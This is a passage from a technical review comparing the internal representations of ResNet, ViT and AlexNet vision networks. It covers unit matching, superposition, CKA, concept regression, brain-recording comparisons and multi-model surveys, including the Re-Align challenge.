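1. Generate 1,600 images and record the response of every unit, at every position, in the generator and in the five networks. For units followed by an activation function, use the value after it.
2. Enlarge the smaller response maps so that all maps have the same size, then correlate each generator unit with each network unit over all images and positions.
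3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
4. Keep the generator units that have a partner in all five networks, and group those that respond alike.

This typically left about 50 concepts. For images of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the angler's head and hand, outlines, shading and skin tone. Because the correlation covers positions as well as images, two matched units must respond in the same place.

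Fifty concepts is a small number compared with the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last stage alone. But each concept needed a matching unit in six networks, so fifty is not an estimate of how many units a ResNet-50 shares with one ViT. Some matched units may also respond to context instead of the named object. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" units of both the generator and a DINO network responded where the tongue would normally be.

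Mutual best matches also occur by chance, so their number needs a baseline. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, provide one. They matched the hidden units of transformers, in separate analyses of language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, and required each unit to be the other's single best match. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size. In trained networks it followed a power law:

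number of shared units = c × (total units)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many shared units, so the shared proportion falls by two thirds. The shared units also became more selective as the networks grew. None of the vision models was an ImageNet-1k classifier, so the exponent may not apply to ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. Still, it suggests that a larger network can share more units with another network even though a higher proportion of its units have no match.

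### Several features in one unit

A unit may have no match in another network because it represents several features at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each unit a mixture of features that rarely occur together, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Two networks can then learn the same features but mix them differently.

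Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers a matching score. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its partner is an equal mixture of n features including that one, their correlation is

1/√n

A unit that mixes uncorrelated features equally has a correlation with each of them of 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. This is why the rotated layer Y in the four-image example has a matching score of 0.71 with layer X, since each unit in Y is an equal mixture of X's two units. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best-matching units share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

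A sparse autoencoder can partly separate such mixtures. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations a from a much longer list of features z, only a few of which may be active at once:

z = TopK(Wa + b),  â = Dz + c

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction in the layer that represents one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the reconstruction â as close to a as possible.

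Longon and colleagues first tried this on toy networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks trained from different seeds mixed the same features differently. Replacing their units with autoencoder features greatly increased the soft matching score for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks being compared had few features in common.

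Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of ViT-B/16s, trained on ImageNet from different seeds, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k. In the ResNet-50s, autoencoder features matched better than the original units at a layer near the output but worse at a layer in the second stage. In the ViTs, they matched better at both depths tested, especially the later one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features in the middle of a ResNet are simple enough to have their own units, so the autoencoder's errors reduce the match more than separating the features improves it.

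The ViT result complements the rotation test by suggesting that two ViTs may share features even if they lack common axes, with each feature represented by a different direction in each network. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true features of a trained ViT, and the autoencoder may have constructed new features instead of recovering those the network uses.

In linear regression, one network's autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's original units better than the first network's original units did. But predicting one network's autoencoder features from the other's worked worse, which Longon and colleagues attribute to the accumulated errors of two autoencoders.

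#### Superposition also affects CKA

Rotating a layer leaves CKA unchanged, so it might seem immune to this problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that it is not. If a network compresses n features z into m units as y = Az, with m smaller than n, the features interfere with one another. For two networks that compress the same features with matrices A₁ and A₂, and for uncorrelated features of equal variance,

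CKA ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / √[tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²)],  where G = AᵀA

CKA depends on how each network packs its features into units, even when both networks have the same features. If the two packing matrices consist of independent, normally distributed random numbers, the expected CKA is about m/(m + n + 1), where m is the number of units and n is the number of features. For 6,144 features packed into 768 units, the width of a ViT-B/16 token, this is only 0.11.

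Liu and colleagues also found that networks with fewer features in common can score higher than networks with identical features. Under the same assumptions, two networks with 2,048 units and 6,144 features each, half of them shared, would have a CKA of 0.125, slightly higher than that of the two narrower networks that share all their features.

These examples exaggerate the effect, because networks trained on the same images probably do not pack their features independently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation does not cover such networks. For pretrained DINO and CLIP models, they found higher similarity between autoencoder features than between the original activations, but neither model is an ImageNet-1k classifier.

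This is another possible reason for low CKA between the late layers of ResNet and ViT. ResNet-50's last stage is much wider than a ViT-B/16 token, so the two may compress their features to different degrees. Longon and colleagues left comparisons between architectures to future work.

### One dictionary for several models

Separate autoencoders produce separate lists of features, which then have to be matched. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead used a single list of 6,144 features for three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and captions) and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. They do not specify in the main text whether that ViT was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and they included no convolutional network.

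Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder, but all three use the same features. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations as z, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three models from z. The loss is the total error:

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − zDⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ contains the activations of model j and Dⱼ is its decoder. The activations come from the patch tokens of each model's final layer.

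To find out which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in each model. They summarised the counts as an entropy, which is 1 if a feature is equally frequent in all three models and 0 if it occurs in only one. Over 1,000 features, or at least 16% of the list, were at the top of this scale. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 (log 2/log 3) expected for a feature equally frequent in two models and absent from the third. Very few features occurred in only one model.

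Agreement between the models was lower on which patches activated a feature than on how often it was active. For about the 100 features that contributed most to the reconstruction, 50–80% of the activations in one model coincided with activations in both others. The average was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Features with more joint activations tended to contribute more to the reconstruction (a correlation of 0.63).

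The shared features included the colors yellow and blue, curves, bolts, dog faces and open animal jaws. Features found only in DINOv2 included box corners and lines converging towards a vanishing point. One SigLIP feature responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star", probably because SigLIP was trained with captions.

The training method favours shared features, because a feature useful to all three models reduces the loss more than one useful to a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues checked the result against ordinary autoencoders trained separately on each model. Only 38% of the shared list had a reasonably close counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the ViT's own autoencoder, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The proportion of shared features therefore depends partly on the training method.

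### Concepts in ResNet-50 and a small ViT

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* compares a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small ViT with 12 blocks. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet-1k, at 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.3% for ViT-S. The paper describes both as trained on ImageNet, but according to its list of checkpoints, ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1k alone, while ViT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned.

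The method examines one class at a time:

1. For each network, collect images that it assigns to the class. Cut each image into 16 patches of 64×64 pixels and enlarge every patch to the network's normal input size.
2. Record the layer's responses to the patches in a table A. For ResNet, average each channel over positions; for ViT, use the CLS token.
3. Approximate the table as A ≈ UW with ten concepts. Each row of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity across units, and U contains the strength of each concept in each patch.
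4. Pool both networks' patches and recalculate the concept strengths.
5. Predict the strengths of one network's concepts from the other network's units by linear regression, with a penalty that favours using few units.
6. Correlate the predicted strengths with the actual ones on held-out images.

A test with a known answer supports the method. Two ResNet-18s learned to identify birds in photographs, some of which contained an added pink square. For one network, the square appeared only with the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped to identify the species. For the other, it appeared at random. The second network's units could not predict the first network's "pink square" concept (the correlation was near 0). They did predict two concepts that the networks shared, the duck's black-and-white plumage and water in the background.

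#### Which layers share concepts

Running the regression for every pair of layers would take too long, so the paper's similarity maps use a quicker score. This score is each concept's highest correlation with any concept in the other network, averaged over concepts and classes. By this score, layers 0 to 25 of ResNet-50 were most similar to blocks 0 to 3 of ViT-S. If ResNet-50 has 49 layers, three for each of its 16 blocks and one at the start, this matches roughly its first half with the first third of ViT-S. Similar concepts therefore appear in ViT-S at about 63% of their relative depth in ResNet-50, within the 50–70% range that Raghu and colleagues found with CKA.

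The offset is more credible because it appears in two such different measures, especially since the CKA maps used networks trained on JFT-300M. It is still not a result for ImageNet-1k training alone, because the ViT had extra pretraining. The early part of the map also depends on the CLS token, which contains little information about the image in the first blocks.

Similarity was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly near the output. The rise conflicts with Raghu and colleagues' finding that the last third of a ViT has no close match in a ResNet. The choice of token may explain the difference, because their maps covered entire layers, whereas ViT predicts the class from the CLS token alone.

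The quicker score can miss shared information. If one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and the other has a separate concept for each, no pair correlates perfectly even though the content is the same. Regression is less affected by this and usually gave higher scores.

#### Whether unshared concepts matter

In the last layer before the classifier, regression predicted most concepts well, typically with correlations above 0.6. Some of the exceptions are easy to interpret. For the barbell class, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, which the regression from ViT-S overestimated for weight plates and other equipment and underestimated for patches with people. For the strawberry class, ResNet-50's units could not reproduce a ViT-S concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries.

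A replacement test checks whether such differences affect classification. It replaces the strengths of one concept with those predicted from the other network, rebuilds the layer's activations as UW and passes them through the original classifier. A control repeats the procedure with strengths predicted from the network's own units, to separate the effect of regression error from that of differences between the networks.

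Replacing an important concept with the other network's prediction of it changed the classifier's output more when the prediction was poor. Replacing an unimportant concept had almost no effect, even when the prediction was poor. Concepts of medium similarity and medium importance accounted for most of the differences between networks. A few concepts, including mixed fruit, were both important and hard to predict. ResNet-50 and ViT-S thus reach similar accuracy partly by using different visual evidence.

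The number of unshared concepts depends on the settings. Increasing the number of concepts per class from 10 to 20 produced disproportionately more dissimilar ones, and a stronger regression penalty lowered similarity. The concept labels are also interpretations based on a few patches. The paper measures the effect of the random seed only on networks trained or fine-tuned on bird photographs, so it is unclear how many of the differences between ResNet-50 and ViT-S would also appear between two ResNet-50s trained with different seeds.

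## AlexNet, ResNet and ViT compared with the same brain recordings

A few studies include AlexNet, a ResNet and a ViT but compare each network with brain recordings instead of with the other two. If layers from all three networks resemble the same brain region, the layers may also resemble one another. This evidence is indirect, and its strength depends on how closely each layer matches the brain.

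*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compares all three architectures with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, but it uses only one layer or attention head from each network, so it can't show where in a network the match occurs. Two studies from 2026 test many layers.

### Eight layers and five brain regions

Kamitani used fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs of objects. Each person saw 1,200 training images once and 50 test images 35 times, and the test images came from categories absent from the training images. The five brain regions were V1, V2, V3 and V4, which process an image roughly in that order, and higher visual cortex (HVC), which includes areas that respond to objects, faces and places. The networks were torchvision's ImageNet-1k versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and ResNet-50 was trained with the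 newer recipe.

One analysis used linear regression to predict each layer's response to an image from the activity of each brain region. The score is how often the predicted response to a test image was closer to the layer's actual response to that image than to its response to another image, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the region that predicted each layer best.

| Sampled layer | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
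|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1 (62%) | V2 (55%) | V2 (56%) |
| 2 | V1 (71%) | V2 (63%) | V4 (66%) |
| 3 | V2 (84%) | V2 (64%) | V4 (70%) |
| 4 | V1 (87%) | V4 (67%) | HVC (68%) |
| 5 | V2 (76%) | V4 (71%) | HVC (75%) |
| 6 | HVC (85%) | HVC (79%) | HVC (64%) |
| 7 | HVC (72%) | V4 (68%) | V3 (51%) |
| 8 | HVC (83%) | HVC (71%) | V3 (62%) |

In all three networks, V1 or V2 predicted the first layer best and HVC predicted some later layers best. The progression was clearest in AlexNet, where HVC became the best predictor at the first fully connected layer. In ViT, HVC was already the best predictor at the fourth sampled layer, two layers earlier than in the other networks. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that a ViT reaches a given representation at a lower relative depth than a ResNet.

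The last two ViT layers don't follow the pattern. V3 predicted them best, but its score for the seventh layer was barely above chance, so that result is weak evidence of which region the layer resembles. The table also lists only the highest-scoring region, which could depend on a small difference between two regions.

The order disappears when the prediction runs the other way, from network to brain. The third sampled ViT layer best predicted all five regions, with scores of 69–74%. In ResNet-50, the third layer was best for every region except V3, where the fifth was. AlexNet's best layers were the fourth for V1, the seventh for V3 and the sixth for the other regions, but its scores were only 57–59%. Kamitani considers these results compatible with the brain's hierarchy. However, if one layer predicts every region best, the result gives no information about the order of processing.

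### Changes between images

Kamitani's main measure asks whether a brain region and a layer respond in compatible ways to the same change, such as the change from an inanimate object to an animal. It works as follows:

1. Take two test images and measure how they differ in an external embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes for each image. Keep only the part of the difference that concerns one property, such as animacy.
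2. Predict the resulting change in the network's layer directly from the embedding.
3. Predict the change in the brain region from the embedding, then translate that into a change in the layer.
4. Measure the mismatch between the two predictions, and divide it by the mismatch for shuffled image pairs.
5. Repeat the comparison in the direction from network to brain, and average the two ratios.

A score of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance-level agreement. The table shows results for DreamSim, an embedding fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. It was the only one of the three embeddings tested that represented all six properties adequately. The trends are rank correlations averaged over the three networks. A positive trend means better agreement in V1 or shallow layers, and a negative trend means better agreement in HVC or deep layers.

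| Property | Trend from V1 to HVC | Trend from layer 1 to 8 | Best single match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | +1.00 | +0.60 | V1 and ResNet-50 layer 4 (0.37) |
| Spatial frequency | +1.00 | +0.43 | V1 and ResNet-50 layer 4 (0.32) |
| Texture energy | +1.00 | +0.26 | V1 and AlexNet layer 2 (0.28) |
| Curvilinearity | +0.80 | −0.55 | V2 and AlexNet layer 4 (0.52) |
| Real-world size | −1.00 | −1.00 | HVC and ResNet-50 layer 7 (0.45) |
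| Animacy | −1.00 | −0.81 | HVC and ResNet-50 layer 6 (0.19) |

Simple properties such as brightness match best in early regions and shallow layers, while size and animacy match best in HVC and deep layers. When Kamitani used the whole difference between images instead of one property, the three networks had almost the same average score (0.58 for AlexNet and ResNet-50, 0.59 for ViT). Across all the single-property scores, the choice of property explained 40% of the variance and the choice of network explained 0.1%.

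This could mean that the networks are alike in these respects, or that the measure is insensitive to their differences. Both predictions start from the same external embedding, which may make any two networks look more alike. In a control without a shared embedding, the average score was 0.95, close to chance. The trends in the table pool the three networks, so they do not establish that ViT itself shows the crossover.

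### Predicting EEG from each layer

In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG locates activity less precisely than fMRI but can follow it from one hundredth of a second to the next. Ten people viewed 16,540 training images and 200 test images, and the analysis used 17 electrodes at the back of the head.

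Baghel and colleagues compressed each layer's responses to 3,000 components and used them to fit a linear regression that predicted the EEG signal at every electrode and time point. They correlated the predicted and measured signals across the test images, averaged the correlations across electrodes and took the highest average across time points.

AlexNet and ResNet-50 were ImageNet classifiers. Of the two transformers, DINOv2 learned without labels and CLIP learned from images and captions, so the results cannot show how a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k alone would compare. The relative depths below are calculated on the assumption that "block2" in ResNet-50 is the second of its four stages and that transformer blocks are numbered from 1.

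| Network | Tokens used | Layer with the highest score | Relative depth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | Second pooling step | 0.25 | 0.654 |
| ResNet-50 | – | Block2 | 0.44 | 0.653 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | CLS | Block 3 | 0.25 | 0.448 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Mean of patches | Block 2 | 0.17 | 0.467 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | CLS and all patches | Block 2 | 0.17 | 0.660 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLS | Block 3 | 0.25 | 0.448 |
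| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Mean of patches | Block 4 | 0.33 | 0.459 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLS and all patches | Block 2 | 0.17 | 0.629 |

Every model predicts the EEG signal best from a layer in the first half of the network, and the best-predicted signal occurs 60–150 milliseconds after the image appears. The transformers' scores depend far more on which tokens are used than on whether the model is DINOv2 or CLIP. With all tokens, DINOv2 matches the convolutional networks, but with the CLS token alone it scores about 0.2 lower. The choice of tokens also moves CLIP's peak from block 2 to block 4, so small differences in peak depth between architectures mean little.

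After the peak, the convolutional networks' scores fall towards the output, and AlexNet's final layer is among the weakest. The later transformer blocks still match the EEG relatively well, especially more than 200 milliseconds after the image appears.

Baghel and colleagues suggest two causes: training on 1,000 classes, which encourages a network to discard other information, and the gradual shrinking of the grid in convolutional networks. Their controls count against the first, because scores also fell with depth in a ResNet-50 trained without labels and in one trained on captions. The second is more plausible, because a ViT keeps all its patch tokens until the last block. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since scores in the ViT's late blocks also held up when only the CLS token was used.

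An ImageNet-trained ViT might decline more than these two did. Mahaut and Baroni found that a ViT classifier lost simple image properties in its late layers while DINOv2 kept them, and the EEG signal may depend on these properties.

### Similar brain scores with different geometry

Mehta and Bonner trained an AlexNet-style network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on much coarser labels than the usual 1,000 classes. To make the labels, they split the ImageNet photographs at the median along the main directions of variation in another network's representations. One split gives two classes, three give eight and six give 64.

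They then compared each network by RSA with fMRI recordings of the ventral stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition, and with human judgements of which objects are alike. The judgements came from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three images. In all three architectures, coarse training could match or exceed 1,000-class training on both comparisons, and eight classes were enough for the AlexNet-style network.

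Mehta and Bonner report only the best layer of each network, chosen on separate images, so their results do not show how the match varies with depth. They do show that two networks can match the brain about equally well without having the same geometry. The same images formed four clearly separated groups in an AlexNet-style network trained on four classes, but these groups overlapped in an AlexNet trained on 1,000. Keeping only the main directions of the 1,000-class representation also did not reproduce the brain scores of a coarsely trained network.

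Training made little difference in early visual areas. For V1 in macaque monkeys, the untrained AlexNet-style network scored higher than any trained network. The early EEG peaks of AlexNet and ResNet-50 might therefore be due in large part to convolution and pooling, which both networks have before training. Baghel and colleagues did not test untrained networks, so their results cannot separate the effect of these operations from the effect of learned features.

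The best-matching layer can also vary between networks that differ only in their random seed. In the comparison with human judgements, one of Mehta and Bonner's three 1,000-class AlexNet-style networks matched best at a later layer than the other two. Neither study with layer-by-layer results used several seeds.

### The bound on indirect similarity

Suppose that two layers' tables of image-to-image dissimilarities have correlations a and b with the same brain table. *When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof of what this implies for the correlation between the layers. Let X, Z and B be the lists of dissimilarities for the two layers and the brain, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each layer's list can be divided into a part that follows the brain and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

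X = aB + √(1 − a²) U

Z = bB + √(1 − b²) V

The correlation between the layers is then

corr(X, Z) = ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] × corr(U, V)

The brain scores do not restrict the correlation between the remainders U and V, which can be anything from −1 to 1. This gives the bound

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] ≤ corr(X, Z) ≤ ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If both layers correlate at 0.6 with the brain, then ab = 0.36 and the square root is 0.64, so the layers' correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

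| Both layers' correlation with the brain | Lowest possible correlation between the layers | Correlation if the remainders are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | −0.85 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

For positive scores, the lower limit is positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Two equal scores must therefore exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71, to guarantee that the layers are positively correlated. The highest RSA score that Kamitani found for any layer and region was only 0.27, between AlexNet's sixth layer and HVC. If a ViT block had reached the same score, its correlation with the AlexNet layer could have been anywhere from −0.85 to 1.

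A strongly negative correlation is unlikely, because both networks learned from similar photographs and their remainders probably have something in common. Noise in the recordings also lowers brain scores. If the recorded table correlated at 0.8 with a noise-free one, two scores of 0.6 would correspond to true scores of 0.75, and the lower limit would rise from −0.28 to 0.13. But brain scores alone don't measure how similar the remainders are.

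Unlike equal scores, unequal scores rule out identical geometry in the two layers. If one layer scores 0.6 and the other 0.2, the correlation between them is at most 0.90.

The EEG scores are even harder to interpret, because regression uses only the part of a layer that helps to predict the signal. Two layers that share only one unit would both get the maximum score if that unit predicted the EEG perfectly. The early peaks in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the transformers are therefore evidence about the order of processing, since each network comes closest to the early EEG response well before its output, but they do not prove that the layers at those peaks have the same features.

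### Known networks in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested how well such comparisons identify an architecture by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture was known. They compared this target network with six candidates, including AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/32. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random seed.

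Linear regression identified the right architecture for most target layers. For several layers of ResNet-18, however, a different network scored higher than the second ResNet-18. One such network was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections that ResNet-18 lacks. A high regression score is therefore weak evidence that two systems process images in the same way.

The correct architecture had the highest CKA score for every target tested, though some others came close. This suggests that architecture affects the representations beyond the variation between seeds. The gaps between scores are hard to judge because Han and colleagues used the ordinary CKA formula, which inflates scores for wide layers, with 3,200 images and 3,000 units from each target layer.

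Comparing layers with several brain regions is a stricter test than comparing them with one. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) measured how well a layer matched each of many visual regions and treated the scores as a profile. They tested 47 models on fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. A region's profile was very stable from one person to another, but models with equivalent scores for one region often had very different profiles. Two layers with clearly different profiles cannot have the same geometry, even if their best scores are equal. The models included ResNets trained on ImageNet-1k but no ViT trained only on that dataset. Kamitani's scores for five regions would allow the same test for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Because all three networks processed the same photographs, their layers could also be compared without the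 brain recordings.

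## Surveys of many models and the choice of test images

Surveys of dozens of models can show whether the differences between a ResNet and a ViT are typical of the two architectures, which a comparison of one pair cannot. These surveys also show how strongly the measured similarity depends on the test images. Most of them cover only the layer before the classifier.

### Thirty-five models in six families

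Wu and colleagues compared their 35 models on the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images. They chose only models trained on ImageNet-1k, so that differences in training data could not explain the results. They name the models but not the exact checkpoints, so readers cannot confirm the training data for every ViT.

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional networks | AlexNet, eight versions of VGG, five ResNets |
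| Supervised ViTs | ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 |
| ConvNeXt | Four sizes |
| Swin | Four sizes |
| Self-supervised convolutional networks | ResNet-50 trained by four methods |
| Self-supervised ViTs | Two trained with DINO, one with MoCo, two with MAE |

A useful measure should give models from the same family higher scores than models from different families. Wu and colleagues quantified this with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

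d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √[(σ²_within + σ²_between)/2]

Here μ_within is the average similarity between models of one family, μ_between is the average similarity between models of two families, and the σ² terms are the variances of the corresponding similarity scores. If ResNets had an average similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.5 to ViTs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, d′ would be 0.3/0.1 = 3.

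The table gives the average d′ over all pairs of families. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen pair from one family scores higher than a randomly chosen mixed pair (chance is 50%). These figures come from an earlier version of the work by Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Measures*, which tested four of the measures.

| Measure | d′ | Same-family pair scores higher |
|---|---|---|
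| RSA | 3.95 | 93% |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | – |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 90% |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 90% |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 81% |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | – |
| SVCCA | 1.02 | – |

Measures that map one layer onto another separate the model families less well as the mapping becomes more flexible. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this is because the families contain much of the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently, or because the flexible measures are insensitive.

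d′ divides the gap between within-family and between-family scores by their spread, so it can be high even when two families differ only slightly. Scores of 0.95 within families and 0.90 between them would give a d′ of 4 if the standard deviation were 0.0125. The statistic also takes the families as given. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are in the same family here, so d′ does not measure how much those two differ. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that the grouping reflects human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge.

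Wu and colleagues averaged each ViT's patch tokens and left out the CLS token, where a standard ViT gathers its class information. This may exaggerate the difference between convolutional networks and ViTs. Repeating the comparison with CLS tokens would show by how much.

### Where the families fall when the measures are combined

Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures by similarity network fusion, a method from genomics. It works as follows:

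1. For each measure, turn the table of model-to-model scores into a network in which similar models have strong links.
2. Make a sparse copy of each network that links every model only to its five nearest neighbours.
3. Update each measure's network by taking the average of the other measures' networks and passing it through the sparse copy. Repeat this several times.
4. Average the resulting networks.

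Fusion strengthens links that several measures support and tends to remove weak links that appear under only one. The fused network had a d′ of 12.42, more than three times the best score from a single measure. Part of this increase may come from the repeated smoothing, which makes the members of a cluster look more alike. The study compares fusion with a simple average of the measures, but not with the same smoothing applied to RSA alone.

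In the fused network, supervised convolutional networks, including AlexNet and the ResNets, formed one cluster and supervised ViTs formed another. ConvNeXt and Swin instead clustered with the MAE models, which learn by filling in hidden patches. Self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised ViTs than to supervised ResNets, so the training method can matter more than the architecture even when the training images are the same.

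The supervised clusters stayed the same when Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images, while the self-supervised ones changed. Wu and colleagues also found that the pattern of similarities between models was more stable across three relative depths for soft matching and the fused network than for CKA and the CCA measures. A CKA ranking of models at the last hidden layer may therefore not hold in the middle of the networks.

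### Which measures track behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with similar representations also make similar decisions. Their 19 models included AlexNet, ResNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, as well as untrained versions of these four. For each of 20 image sets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representation, usually from the layer before its original classifier. They then compared the models' class scores, confusions between classes and misclassified images.

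| Measure | Correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The untrained models probably account for some of these correlations. They behave very differently from trained ones, and Procrustes separated the two groups well (d′ = 3.73), while linear predictivity did not (d′ = 0.55). Bo and colleagues explain that a trained network can accurately predict an untrained network's responses, so linear predictivity gives the pair a high score even though they behave differently. This supports the view that flexible measures are insensitive.

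Behaviour barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers. The best behavioural measure separated them with a d′ of only 0.61, compared with 1.61 for soft matching, the best representational measure. If the scores are normally distributed, a d′ of 0.61 means that two models of the same type behave more alike than a mixed pair only about two thirds of the time. Much of the difference in geometry between a ResNet and a ViT therefore seems to have little effect on their decisions, at least when a linear classifier makes them.

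### Whether similarities carry over to other images

A survey on one image set is of limited use if another set would rank the models differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated the CKA of every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image sets, then correlated the 2,016 scores from one set with those from another. The average correlation was 0.76, so the order of the pairs was broadly stable across image sets, though least stable for pairs with intermediate scores.

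The training objective had the largest effect on stability. Similarities between self-supervised models carried over best to other image sets, while those between supervised models carried over less well. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised models fit their features to the categories in their training labels, and that these features may not suit other images. Similarities among convolutional networks were about as stable as those among transformers, and similarities between the two types were slightly less stable.

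Ciernik and colleagues also saw no obvious clusters by architecture, whereas Wu and colleagues found separate clusters for supervised convolutional networks and ViTs. The choice of models may explain the difference. The 64 models in Ciernik and colleagues' study differ in training data as well as objective, and none of those trained on images and text used ImageNet-1k, which can hide an effect of architecture. Wu and colleagues held the training data fixed, so their result is more relevant to AlexNet, ResNet and ViT trained on ImageNet-1k. But all three are supervised classifiers, the group whose similarities depend most on the test images.

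### The Re-Align Challenge: 20 similar models

The Re-Align Workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference ran a competition in choosing models and images, described in *The Re-Align Hackathon* (Re-Align Workshop, 2026). Entrants in the Blue Team track had to choose the 20 models with the most similar representations from a fixed list of 141. Entrants in the Red Team track had to choose 1,000 images on which models' representations differ most. The images could come from the ImageNet validation set or from ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The organisers specified which layer of each model to use.

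Each Blue entry's score was its average CKA over all 190 pairs of chosen models, on images hidden from participants. The Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports* records seven submissions, with 81 Blue and 90 Red attempts, and five accepted reports.

*Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winning Blue entry at the Re-Align Workshop, treated the models as points in a network and their CKA scores as the strengths of the links. The task was then to find the 20 points with the strongest links among them. There are far too many combinations to check, so the team built good sets step by step and improved them by swapping models in and out. They used about 5,000 images of their own in place of the hidden ones.

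The search chose mostly small convolutional networks, along with DenseNet-121 and VGG-11. The team had expected it to favor ViTs, partly because Sirikova and Chan's *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) had identified architecture family as the main influence on similarity. Another Blue entry, the Re-Align Workshop's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, tested several kinds of model set on the hidden images. The table combines the results of the two reports.

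| Set of 20 models | Average CKA on hidden images |
|---|---|
| Mostly small convolutional networks (winner) | 0.759 |
| Larger ResNet-type networks | 0.736 |
| ResNet-type networks, many with blurring steps, and some attention hybrids | 0.729 |
| ViTs only | 0.70 |
| ViTs and attention hybrids | 0.69 |
| Mixed convolutional networks and ViTs | 0.68 |
| Leaderboard baseline | 0.556 |

The winning team suggests that small networks have so little capacity that they must find similar solutions, while ViTs have enough to find different ones. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop abstract on both of the team's winning entries, uses this idea to argue against explaining similarity mainly by architecture.

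The evidence for this is limited. A ViT-only set scored only 0.49 and 0.39 on the team's own images, so the team never submitted one. The other entry's ViT-only set scored 0.70 on the hidden images, so the gap between small convolutional networks and ViTs may be about 0.06, much less than the team's own images suggested. The search also did not vary capacity within a fixed architecture. VGG-11 is not a small network, since its first fully connected layer alone has over 100 million weights (7×7×512×4,096), more than all of ViT-B/16.

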